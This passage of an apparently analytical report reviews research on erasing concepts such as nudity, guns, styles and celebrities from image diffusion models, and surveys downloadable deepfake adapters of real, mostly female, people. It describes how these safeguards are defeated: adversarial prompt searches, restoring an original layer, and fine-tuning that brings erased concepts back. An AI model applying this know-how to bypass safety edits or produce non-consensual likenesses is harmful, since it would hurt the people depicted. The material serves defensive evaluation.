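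Concept directions don't always damage the picture. The difference-of-means vectors that Chrabąszcz and colleagues used on Z-Image hardly changed how well harmless pictures matched their captions. The damage from SAE features seems to come from the strong suppression needed to remove a concept. When Cassano and colleagues tried weaker suppression on horses, the horses still appeared in the pictures.

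### Replacing patches instead

The remedy uses the features only to find the object. It marks every patch where at least one of the concept's features is more active than that feature's average, along with the neighboring patches. It then replaces the activations of each marked patch with those of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same picture. If a horse covers 60 of the 256 patches, each of the 60 becomes a copy of some patch of grass, fence or sky, and the remaining denoising steps turn the copied patches into a coherent scene. Because the model produced all the activations at the same denoising step, they stay close to its normal range, and there is no intervention strength to tune.

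The team applied patch replacement to SAeUron, SAEmnesia and G-SAE, another supervised SAE that other researchers developed for language models. The table gives percentages for object removal on UnlearnCanvas.

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Other objects retained | Styles retained | Average | Pictures with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 82.3 | 57.0 |
| with patch replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 16.3 |
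| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 49.8 |
| with patch replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 89.9 | 43.1 |
| with patch replacement | 94.0 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 22.5 |

The best average, 95.33%, is slightly higher than SalUn's 94.28%, and patch replacement does not change the model's weights. However, that average covers only objects and ignores artefacts. If it includes the share of clean pictures, SAEmnesia with patch replacement scores 91.4%, slightly more than the 90.9% for G-SAE with patch replacement. Patch replacement mainly improves picture quality. When human raters preferred one of two pictures, they chose patch replacement over SAEmnesia's suppression in 95.5% of cases. In about a fifth of all comparisons, they rated both pictures as bad.

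Marking the neighbouring patches was essential for SAeUron. Without this step, its unlearning accuracy was only 49.1%, presumably because traces of an object spread beyond its outline. This may also be why copying the nearest unmarked patch worked less well than copying a random one.

Patch replacement is limited by how well the SAE detects a concept. It cut the share of SAeUron's pictures with artefacts from 98% to 4% for birds but only from 57% to 53% for dogs, and the share stayed at 31% for humans. The team attributes such differences to detection quality. With an SAE for the faster SDXL Turbo, the pictures became much cleaner, but unlearning accuracy rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Nudity detections fell from 47 to 27 with one SAEmnesia feature and from 9 to 7 with two, but rose from 18 to 21 with SAeUron.

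Patch replacement also does not improve robustness against adversarial prompts. After an automatic search for prompts that bring the object back, unlearning accuracy was 34.2% for SAeUron alone and 28.3% with patch replacement. For SAEmnesia, it was 57.5% alone and 56.2% with patch replacement. These results probably exaggerate how often the object returns. When Cywiński and Deja examined successful attacks on SAeUron, the pictures resembled the object only slightly more than before, with a CLIP score of 0.240 instead of 0.233. When a picture does not contain the object, the classifier can still assign the object's label by chance, and the search can stop there.

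### Stopping a picture before it is finished

A program that can detect a concept during generation can also stop generating the image. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that runs after the usual filter on the prompt and before the usual filter on the finished picture. Although it doesn't use an SAE, it also relies on a simple calculation on the activations to reveal the concept.

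Guidance runs the model twice, with and without the prompt, and the detector compares the activations in one middle layer between the two runs. Their difference shows what the prompt adds at that point in generation. For each channel (one number in the activations, tracked across all positions), the detector records the average difference and its root mean square. The root mean square captures opposite changes that cancel out in the average. For example, a channel that changes by 2, −2, 2 and −2 at four positions has an average of 0, like a channel that doesn't change at all, but its root mean square is 2. Using both numbers, the detector caught 94.5% of unsafe prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 85.9% using the averages alone.

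A linear classifier turns these numbers into a risk score. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each generator and each kind of content, using 144 examples of the content and 256 harmless ones. They used no adversarial prompts in training but tested the detector on several collections of them, with five generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image.

After five of 50 denoising steps, the detector caught 88.4% of the nudity prompts and 85.2% of the violence prompts, again with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At the same rate, a classifier that reads only the prompt caught between 11% and 46% of the prompts in the six nudity collections.

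The team got exactly 5% false alarms at step five by setting the threshold on the same harmless prompts it used for the test, so a provider using step five alone couldn't expect quite the same result. With a threshold set beforehand on separate prompts, the detector wrongly stopped 15.9% of harmless pictures at step five. Combining steps 5, 10 and 15 reduced this to 4.2%, so the team makes its decision after step 15. That still saves 61% to 72% of the time needed to generate a blocked picture.

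Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones are harder to classify. The detector wrongly flagged 5.3% of 1,600 such prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 38.4% for the text classifier. The comparison favours the new detector because the team had adapted it with 200 prompts from the same benchmark.

The detector depends on guidance, so it would need changes for fast models such as Z-Image-Turbo that skip the second run. Like other filters, it protects only models the provider hosts.

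### Auditing erased models with features

An SAE can also show how erasure has changed a model's activations. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six erasure methods this way on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD, UCE and MACE. They chose 13 concepts: four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

Their prompts come in pairs that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. The team trains the SAEs only on the original model, then applies them to both models so that each feature has the same meaning in both. They measure how much each feature's activation differs between the two prompts in a pair, and look for features with a large, consistent difference in the original model that has mostly disappeared in the erased one. If a feature's activation is 4 higher for cats than for dogs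 before erasure and 1 higher afterwards, erasure has removed three-quarters of the difference.

For a few dozen of these features, the probe adds the original differences back to the erased model's activations as a single direction used for every prompt. The control assigns the same values to randomly chosen features. A concept counts as recovered if the share of pictures showing it is at least 20 percentage points higher than with the control and the difference is statistically significant.

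Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough cases in which the original model generated the concept and the erased model didn't. The concept came back in 40 of those 67: 21 of 23 for objects, all 5 for nudity, 9 of 20 for copyrighted material and 5 of 19 for styles. The total of 40 is generous because it counts the better result from two ways of choosing the layers, which on their own recovered the concept in 22 and 37 combinations.

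An image classifier may also respond to a fragment of a concept. Some pictures had the texture of cat fur but no cat, which fits the finding that pushing SAE features tends to spoil pictures. The strongest check is a later test on new scenes, with the direction fixed in advance. For cats after erasure with UCE, the classifier detected a cat in 76% of pictures in the main experiment but in only 7 of 48 (15%) in the new test, below the team's own threshold for recovery. It detected none with the random control. In a sample checked by people, 10 of 20 pictures showed a cat in the right scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. A small trial on Flux gave 11 of 48 against 8 of 48, hardly a difference.

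Even a clear recovery doesn't show how much of the concept the erased model still held, because the added direction comes from the original model and carries information about the concept. It could even produce the concept when the prompt didn't mention it. The random control shows that disturbance alone doesn't explain the recovery, but as with inversion, only a test on a model that had never learned the concept could show how much the direction supplies by itself. Shi and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that erased models can still respond to such directions. A failed recovery is also weak evidence of removal, because another direction may work better. For styles, a plain average difference without an SAE brought the concept back in 37% of pictures, compared with 24% for the sparse direction.

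### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

Users with the weights can simply delete an SAE, so Kumar and colleagues designed BLOCK as a permanent part of the model. It replaces a layer that carries text information from the text encoder to the image network. In place of that layer, BLOCK installs a *transcoder*, which has almost the same equations as an SAE:

z = TopK(W(enc) × x + b(enc))

ŷ = W(dec) × z + b(dec)

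An SAE learns to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder learns to reproduce the output y that the original layer computes from x. Once the transcoder's output ŷ is close enough to y, the transcoder can replace the original layer in the generator. Training needs only the text encoder and that one layer, so no images have to be generated. It took about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 11 minutes for the smaller version of Infinity.

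To remove a concept, BLOCK finds the features that are active for the words that name it, and rewrites their columns in W(dec) so that those words produce the same output as an empty token. Suppose "Van Gogh" were a single token that activates features 1 and 2 at strengths 4 and 2, while the empty token activates features 3 and 4 at 1 and 3. BLOCK replaces column 1 with ¼ of column 3, and column 2 with 3/2 of column 4. The output for "Van Gogh" is then

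4 × (¼ × column 3) + 2 × (3/2 × column 4) = column 3 + 3 × column 4

which is exactly the output for the empty token, apart from the shared constant. The edit takes about a second and needs no strength setting. But it redirects every feature that is active for the name, including any that other words use. SAeUron's score would exclude features that are more active elsewhere, whereas BLOCK relies on the transcoder to give different concepts different features.

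Kumar and colleagues tested BLOCK on the objects in the UnlearnCanvas benchmark and ten of its styles. The benchmark's style classifier recognised only 2% to 6% of styles in pictures from these newer models, so they used a vision-language model instead. The table shows the share of pictures in which the removed concept was still recognisable, calculated from their unlearning accuracies, alongside the recognition rates for the unedited models.

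| Model | Styles: unedited | Styles: UCE | Styles: BLOCK | Objects: unedited | Objects: UCE | Objects: BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% | 38.2% | 30.4% | 94.3% | 15.6% | 32.0% |
| Flux.1-dev | 31.8% | 32.6% | 11.4% | 95.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Infinity, 2 billion parameters | 38.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% | 95.6% | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Infinity, 8 billion parameters | 63.2% | 23.3% | 14.6% | 96.4% | 24.7% | 9.8% |

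The unedited rates matter most for Flux, which seldom draws these styles recognisably even before editing. The unedited model would have scored 68% on unlearning accuracy for styles, so UCE's 67% is not evidence that it removed them. BLOCK did remove styles in Flux. It was better than UCE everywhere except on objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where almost a third of BLOCK's pictures still showed the object. However, BLOCK retained other objects better in that model (93% against 82%).

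BLOCK also held up well when Kumar and colleagues removed up to ten concepts one after another, while UCE's accumulated edits damaged the model. On the I2P prompts, BLOCK reduced nudity detections in Flux from 605 to 153. UCE reduced them to 173, with more loss of picture quality. Like the SAE methods, BLOCK had difficulty with concepts missing from the transcoder's training data. Its unlearning accuracy was 53% for unfamiliar styles and 71% for familiar ones.

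### Whether the edit survives in users' hands

Kumar and colleagues describe BLOCK as non-removable even when users have full access to the model. This is right in one sense, because the edited file has no separate safety module that a user could delete, and it doesn't contain the original layer. Removing the transcoder would leave a gap where the text information should pass through, and replacing the text encoder wouldn't undo the edit either.

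But the missing layer is easy to find if the original model is public, as it is for all the models in the test. BLOCK leaves the rest of the generator unchanged, so a user could put the original layer back, or run the original file instead. For these models, BLOCK protects only people who choose the edited version or use a service that runs it.

The claim is stronger if a developer edits a model before its first release and never publishes the original layer. Even then, BLOCK changes only what the image network receives for certain words, not what the network can draw. In Lu and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance rather than destruction. Steering inside the image network, an unusual seed, an uploaded picture or further training might still produce the concept.

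Kumar and colleagues report robustness tests with adversarial prompts, which pass through the transcoder like any others. In four such tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5, between 25% and 37% of the attacks succeeded against BLOCK, compared with 58% to 67% against the unedited model. These figures describe what someone who can only write prompts might achieve. A user with the weights can also change the vectors after they leave the transcoder, when the edit can no longer affect them.

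## What further training does to an erased model

People who download an image generator often fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a small set of new pictures, for example to make it draw their own dog or match a house style. Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when none of the new pictures shows it. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that some companies also sell fine-tuning for models whose weights they keep private, so the problem isn't limited to models with open weights.

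### Erasing, then training on harmless pictures

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the resulting models on harmless pictures. They called the return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". Five of the methods (ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn and EraseDiff) appear in earlier sections. The other two are SDD, which trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and SHS, which retrains the weights that matter most for the concept, as SalUn does.

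The team erased 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds) and four kinds of unsafe content (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm). The new training pictures showed related subjects but left out the erased concepts. For example, after erasing the 100 celebrities, the team trained on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities, including George Takei and Kristen Stewart. The paper describes such pictures as "seemingly unrelated", but this overstates the difference, since faces have a lot in common.

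The table shows how often, in percent, automatic classifiers recognised the erased concept before and after fine-tuning. SDD has no result for unsafe content because it left the model unable to draw anything.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
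| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Some of these erasures had hardly worked even before further training. SalUn left the objects recognisable in 83% of pictures, so further training could restore little. The clearest reversal is EraseDiff's on objects, which went from almost never recognisable to almost always recognisable. The Iron Man figures are the least certain because that test used only five prompts.

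UCE was by far the most stable method. When the team fine-tuned UCE's models with adapters, the erased concepts did not return, so the table shows the results of training all the weights. The team suggests that UCE holds up because it maps a celebrity's name directly to something general, such as "a person". Its stability on unsafe content means less, because about two-thirds of the pictures were still unsafe after erasure.

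UCE's stability under fine-tuning also doesn't show that it removes concepts, since it was the method most vulnerable to optimised text vectors in the tests by Lu and colleagues. Training on pictures with other names apparently does little to alter UCE's changes to the erased names.

With ESD, erased concepts returned much more strongly as the number of celebrities or objects erased at once grew. The other six methods showed no such trend. The team also tested three of the methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found a similar pattern. Recognition of celebrities rose from 29% to 93% for ESD and stayed below 1% for UCE.

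### Cars in pictures of planes

Sometimes the erased concept came back when the prompt was for something else, which Suriyakumar and colleagues call incidental resurgence. One fine-tuned model, from which the team had erased cars, generated a car when prompted for an aeroplane.

It was rare. The team tried about 2,000 prompts for objects they had not erased, and counted only cases in which the model had not made the same mistake before fine-tuning. These are the percentages:

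| Method | Three objects erased | Five objects erased |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| UCE | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| MACE | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| ESD | 0.02 | 0 |
| SalUn, SHS, EraseDiff | 0 | 0 |

The paper lists ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD as vulnerable and the other three as apparently robust. For ESD, though, 0.02% of 2,000 prompts is less than one picture per run, so ESD hardly differs from the robust group. Some of the other cases may be ordinary variation between pictures, since a photo of an aeroplane can have a car in it.

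After further training, an erased object sometimes appears in pictures whose prompts don't mention it. This doesn't seem to be a more severe form of the object coming back when named. Objects erased with EraseDiff came back almost completely when the prompt named them and never when it didn't. Objects erased with UCE barely came back when named, but they appeared in a few pictures whose prompts didn't mention them.

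### Training on the concept itself

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether light fine-tuning aimed at an erased concept can restore it. They erased ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ESD and UCE, and then retrained each model in two ways. The table shows the average share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object.

| Erasure method | Unedited model | After erasure | First retraining | Second retraining |
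|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Models erased with UCE barely changed when Suriyakumar and colleagues trained them on other things, but training that targeted the erased concept brought that concept back. These results are averages, and individual concepts varied a lot. Golf balls, for example, were still recognisable in 68.5% of UCE's pictures after erasure, and the second retraining lowered that to 15%.

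Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves the underlying ability largely intact. Their results are compatible with that but don't establish it, because training a model to draw something can also teach it something new. The style scores suggest that the retraining did teach the model something new. After ESD and the second retraining, the similarity score for Caravaggio was 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the unedited model. If the training had only restored an old ability, the score should have stopped near 0.23.

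The first retraining looks more like a return of the old ability, because ESD's recovered rates follow the unedited model's object by object. The unedited model drew recognisable cassette players only 7% of the time, and the retrained model did so 10% of the time. For French horns, both rates were 100%. But this method trains on a model's prediction for the concept, and the paper's notation doesn't make clear whether the erased or the unedited model supplied it. If the unedited model did, the retraining would have copied the concept back in.

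### Four photos of a dog

The training pictures in *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) were much less related to the erased concepts. Li and colleagues erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then used four photos to teach each model to draw one particular dog. They were testing *erasure persistence*, their term for a concept staying suppressed after fine-tuning on something else.

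They compared their own method, SHACE, with six existing ones, three of which have not yet been described in this report. SPM adds a small adapter that suppresses the concept, Co-Erasing learns from pictures of the concept as well as from its name, and ResAlign takes later fine-tuning into account during the erasure. The table shows how often, in percent, ordinary prompts produced the erased concept. The ranges cover three common ways of fine-tuning, one of which trains an adapter.

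| Method | Nudity, before | Nudity, after | Guns, before | Guns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 52 | 70–83 | 26 | 28–32 |
| SPM | 44 | 52–60 | 22 | 24–30 |
| ESD | 44 | 34–57 | 2 | 6–24 |
| UCE | 28 | 53–58 | 8 | 10–14 |
| Co-Erasing | 2 | 17–30 | 0 | 10–14 |
| ResAlign | 12 | 12–14 | 4 | 4–8 |
| SHACE | 2 | 2–6 | 0 | 2–6 |

Training on photos of a dog brought back much less than training on photos of other celebrities had. For Van Gogh's style, no method's rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Nudity was the exception, with even UCE losing about half of its effect. Nudity often appears without a name in the prompt, and Suriyakumar and colleagues didn't include it, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. The nudity count again includes feet, armpits and bellies, so a change in how people dress or pose could raise it.

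A developer can't tell from a test at release whether erasure will survive further training, and Co-Erasing is the clearest example. Before fine-tuning, it suppressed nudity as well as SHACE did. After fine-tuning, prompts optimised to get past the erasure produced nudity in up to 77% of cases, compared with 12% before.

In the gun test, all seven models' images also matched everyday captions better after one kind of training on dogs. For example, ESD's CLIP score rose from 0.302 to 0.312. The training may have repaired some of the general damage from erasure and restored part of the erased concept along with it.

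In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of breakdown in Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer. They warn that a provider could easily miss it because the fine-tuned model still produces good pictures. For most of the methods that were initially robust, training adapters did less harm than training all the weights. But adapters can still do harm, and Suriyakumar and colleagues used them for all the large reversals in their table.

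### Keeping the erasure out of stable parts

Li and colleagues' remedy rests on an observation about attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Fine-tuning changes some heads much less than others. To find the stable ones, the team fine-tuned the unedited model on harmless subjects and compared each head's output before and after. They took the eight directions in which a head's output varied most and calculated

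similarity = |U₀ᵀU|² / 8

where the columns of U₀ and U are those directions before and after training. The similarity is 1 if the head still works in the same directions and 0 if the new ones are all perpendicular to the old. The team also checked that the output kept its usual size.

After erased models were fine-tuned, the outputs of their stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads. An erasure stored in the stable heads might therefore be easy to undo. SHACE uses a training target like ESD's but freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure, so only the rest of the network can change.

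The team's own controls support freezing heads more than they support choosing stable ones. These are the results for guns, in percent:

| Heads frozen during erasure | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | Optimised prompts, before | Optimised prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34 | 4 | 44 |
| 30 most stable | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 30 at random | 2 | 4 | 34 | 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0 | 4 | 28 | 38 |

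With ordinary prompts, freezing the least stable heads worked as well as freezing the most stable. The figures are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts, so 4% and 6% would differ by one picture. With optimised prompts, freezing the stable heads worked much better, but most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then added 6 points for the stable heads and 8 to 10 for the others. The choice of heads seems to affect mainly how well the erasure works at the start.

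SHACE did hold up in other tests. Tripling the length of the dog training raised the gun rate only from 6% to 8%. The method also worked with other training subjects, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and with two kinds of fine-tuning that weren't used to choose the heads. The models could still learn the new dog, so SHACE doesn't work by making them untrainable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor any other method that edits weights can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone trains the model on that concept.

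### Dormant or relearned

An erased concept can return after further training for two reasons. The concept may have been dormant, meaning that the erased model still held most of what it needed to draw it and training only restored access. Or the erasure may have worked, and the model quickly relearned the concept with the help of related things it could still draw.

Relearning can't explain why erased celebrities reappear after a model is trained on pictures of other people. Pictures of George Takei contain no information about what Andrew Garfield looks like, so if an erased model generates a recognisable Garfield after training on Takei, his likeness must have survived somewhere in the weights. This makes harmless fine-tuning better evidence of dormancy than retraining on the concept, even though it is a much weaker intervention. The argument is weaker for nudity, which a model might assemble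 from the skin and bodies in other training images.

*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) argues that an erased model recalls a concept rather than learning it anew, because a few examples are enough to restore it. But Li and colleagues' models learned to generate an unfamiliar dog from four photos, so learning from a few examples doesn't show that a model knew the subject before.

It is less clear why training on harmless pictures restores an erased concept. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to erasure that leaves the weights close to their original values and never settles at a stable point, so that ordinary training moves them back toward those values. Shared directions may also contribute, because training on other celebrities restores the features that all faces share.

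Suriyakumar and colleagues try to derive the return mathematically. In their simplified model, the predicted noise is a matrix W times the noisy picture, and erasure has set W to zero in the concept's directions. They then give a lower bound for the training gradient in those directions:

size of gradient ≥ 2√(1 − a) × √γ

where γ measures how far the directions that the new pictures train overlap with the erased ones. They conclude that any overlap brings back some of the concept.

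The simplified model doesn't quite support this. Its weights change even without any overlap, because the added noise reaches every direction and the model has to predict it. Take one erased direction at a = 0.36, where the noise has a factor of 0.8. If the new pictures are all zero in that direction, the mixture there is 0.8 times the noise, so training moves the weight from 0 to the best value, 1/0.8 = 1.25. The original weight would have been 0.8 if the original training pictures had a variance of 1 in this direction. With a weight of 1.25, the model removes everything in this direction as noise, so the concept doesn't appear. A gradient in the erased directions therefore shows that the weights will change, but doesn't show that they will return to their original values.

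### The missing control

Comparing the erased model with one that never saw the concept would distinguish between the two explanations. If both get the same new examples and the erased model learns faster, it must have kept something. *Lost but not erased* (2026) makes this comparison for speech models that had learned German and then lost it. They relearned it faster than models that had never heard German. The advantage was smallest when the researchers swapped the earliest layers between the two kinds of model, so those layers evidently held much of what remained.

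For Stable Diffusion, the control would require training a large model from scratch without the concept. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures how quickly erased versions relearn nudity, but it compares them with the unedited model. This shows how far an erased model is from full ability, but not how far it is from a model that never learned the concept.

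Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, trained the proper control for two small image generators. These were variational autoencoders, which draw a picture in a single pass. The researchers removed the digit 1 from a generator of handwritten digits and male faces from a generator of portraits. They then gave each model 20 examples of what it had lost and calculated

ratio = rise in the erased model / rise in the control

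where the rise is the increase in the share of pictures showing the lost content. If 28% more of an erased model's pictures showed it and 20% more of the control's did, the ratio would be 1.4. A model that had kept nothing, and was otherwise like the control, would score 1.

For faces, the ratio was between 1.33 and 1.53 with all four removal methods, so the models had kept something about male faces. For digits, it was between 0.26 and 0.32 with five of the six methods and 0 with the sixth, which had wrecked the generator. Mandal and Gottwald take the low ratios as a sign that their method had removed the digit. But a model that had only lost the digit should learn it as fast as the control. Learning three times more slowly suggests that the removal left behind something that hinders drawing a 1, which could hide remaining knowledge. Each ratio comes from a single run with 128 pictures.

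Mandal and Gottwald also tested removal on a large diffusion transformer, but they did not train a control for it because that would have taken too much compute. They found that ESD was particularly resistant to relearning in this model, whereas Liu and Zhang almost completely restored the objects ESD had erased from Stable Diffusion. The transformer generates images from a fixed list of categories instead of written prompts, and the two teams retrained their models differently, so either difference could explain the conflict. None of these studies compares an erased text-to-image diffusion model with one that never saw the concept.

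## Downloadable deepfake models and the European ban

Further training can bring back an erased concept, but people mostly use it to teach a generator something new, often a real person's face. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models made to depict real people, which they call deepfake models. These had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. A deepfake here means a realistic picture of an identifiable person, made without their consent, whether or not it is sexual.

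### How the survey counted

The large figure comes from one site, Civitai, where users share and tag models. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model tagged "Celebrity" from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 each. Uploaders had tagged 80% of them as LoRA adapters.

This count depends on uploaders' tags, so it leaves out untagged and privately shared models. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, because one person may download dozens of models and never use them, while another may make thousands of pictures with one.

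The team searched Civitai and Hugging Face, another large hosting site, for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. They excluded copies and little-used models, and on Civitai they kept only adapters. They labelled the remaining 15,349 models by hand, using the names and descriptions. They counted a model as a deepfake model if its name or description identified a real person, either directly or by implication, for example through a character the person had played.

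| Base model | Deepfake models on Hugging Face | Deepfake models on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11.2%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35.3%) |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because only the Civitai column is limited to adapters.

About 96% of the roughly 2,080 hand-labelled deepfake models in this table portrayed women. That figure does not cover all 35,000 models, but the rest of the evidence is consistent with it. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 portrayed a woman, one a man and two mixed groups.

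Uploads of celebrity models rose sharply in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Deepfake models made up 44% of the Flux adapters in that month's sample. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to Flux's better images and to how few resources people need to adapt it. The timing is consistent with this, but the survey doesn't rule out other causes, such as the growth of the site itself.

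The team suggests that hosting sites could slow the supply by banning the most active uploaders. One account had uploaded 975 celebrity models, but these made up under 3% of the total, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model. Not all the subjects were famous. More than 1,000 models carried an Instagram tag, and one portrayed a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

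### Signs of sexual use

The number of these models that people use for sexual pictures is much less certain. Of the celebrity models on Civitai, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had "nude" and 0.1% had "nsfw" (not safe for work). In the hand-labelled sample, 257 models counted as both deepfake and sexual, mostly because they portrayed adult film performers.

The sites' rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit labels. Civitai prohibited suggestive portrayals of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues found that the rule covered the pictures on the site and did not expressly cover the models, so uploaders could comply by choosing harmless sample pictures. Hugging Face's rules were broader and prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. The site still hosted almost 200 deepfake models, and the team found no mention of consent in any of the model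 descriptions it examined.

The researchers didn't generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so the survey can't show what the models produce. It documents a very large supply of models of real women and some open signs of sexual intent, but not what share of the 15 million downloads led to sexual images.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, so the survey describes the site under its older rules. Removing a listing stops new downloads from that page but does not delete copies people already have.

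### Why an adapter resembles a concept direction

The survey counted files without examining their contents. It can't show how often people use steering to make these pictures, because someone who adds a vector to a model's activations at home isn't included in the count. But most of the files were adapters, which work in a similar way to steering.

A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix W. An adapter leaves W alone and adds a second, much simpler matrix:

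output = Wx + α × B(Ax)

If W has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, it contains 9,437,184 numbers. In an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 rows of 3,072 numbers and B has 16 columns of 3,072 numbers, which makes 98,304 in total. This is about 1% of the number in W, so adapters are quick to train and small enough to share.

Multiplying the input by A produces 16 numbers, each measuring how well the input matches one row of A. Each number then multiplies one column of B. So each column of B is a direction that the adapter adds to the layer's output, and the matching row of A determines how much of it to add. Unlike ordinary steering, which adds the same vector for every input, an adapter can add a lot for one input and nothing for another, much as a sparse autoencoder's features contribute only where they are active.

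A rank-1 example shows the difference. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, A has the single row (1, 0), and B has the single column (0, 2). The input (3, 1) has a dot product of 3 with A's row, so at α = 1 the adapter adds 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6). The input (0, 4) has a dot product of 0 with that row, so the adapter adds nothing.

| Scale α | Output for (3, 1) | Output for (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (3, −5) | (0, 4) |
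| 0 | (3, 1) | (0, 4) |
| 0.5 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 1 | (3, 7) | (0, 4) |

The user can change the scale α, a single number, without any new training. Within one layer, the adapter's effect is exactly proportional to α, but its effect across the whole network isn't, because each changed layer alters the input to the next.

An adapter is also a direction in a simpler sense. All the weights of a model together form one long vector, and an adapter is a direction in that space, along which the user moves α steps from the original model. The task-vector method of Pham and colleagues erases a concept by moving backward along such a direction. A user can also add αBA to W permanently, which produces an ordinary model file with no separate adapter to detach.

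### Sliders for age and weather

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave a harmless demonstration of scaling in *Concept Sliders*. They trained adapters that each control one attribute, such as a person's age or the weather in a scene. The training target resembles that of ESD, their erasure method:

target = e(prompt) + η[e(more) − e(less)]

For age, the neutral prompt might be "person", with "very old person" as "more" and "very young person" as "less". The frozen original model makes a prediction for each of the three prompts, and the adapter learns to reproduce the target from the neutral prompt alone. The difference in brackets is the same kind that guidance uses, but training stores its effect in the weights.

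After training, a larger α makes the person look older and a negative α makes them look younger. The sample pictures change gradually with α, and several sliders can work on one picture at once.

An age slider can pick up other attributes, just as the vector for glasses picked up age. To reduce this, Gandikota and colleagues add the same protected attribute, such as a particular race, to both the "old" and "young" prompts, and repeat this for other values of the attribute. The difference between the prompts should then contain age but not race. For attributes that are hard to describe in words, they train sliders on pairs of pictures instead.

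### Adding someone the model has never seen

An age slider changes how strongly an attribute appears, and the model could already draw old people. Deepfake adapters often have to add a likeness that the model can't yet draw. Stable Diffusion was presumably trained on many pictures of a film star, so an adapter may only sharpen a likeness the model already had. It was probably trained on few or no pictures of someone with a small Instagram following, so that person's likeness has to come from the photos used to train the adapter.

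An adapter can hold that information. A single steering vector for a layer of this width has 3,072 numbers, while a rank-16 adapter has 98,304 for one matrix and usually changes many matrices. Training also fits those numbers directly to pictures of the person. According to model descriptions and online tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 20 photos and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer can be enough. The team didn't test this, but it is plausible because Li and colleagues taught their models to draw a particular dog from four photos.

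Downloadable deepfake models differ from a vector only in degree, because someone could also train a vector on photos of a person. But a vector can store far less information and depends more on what the later layers can already generate.

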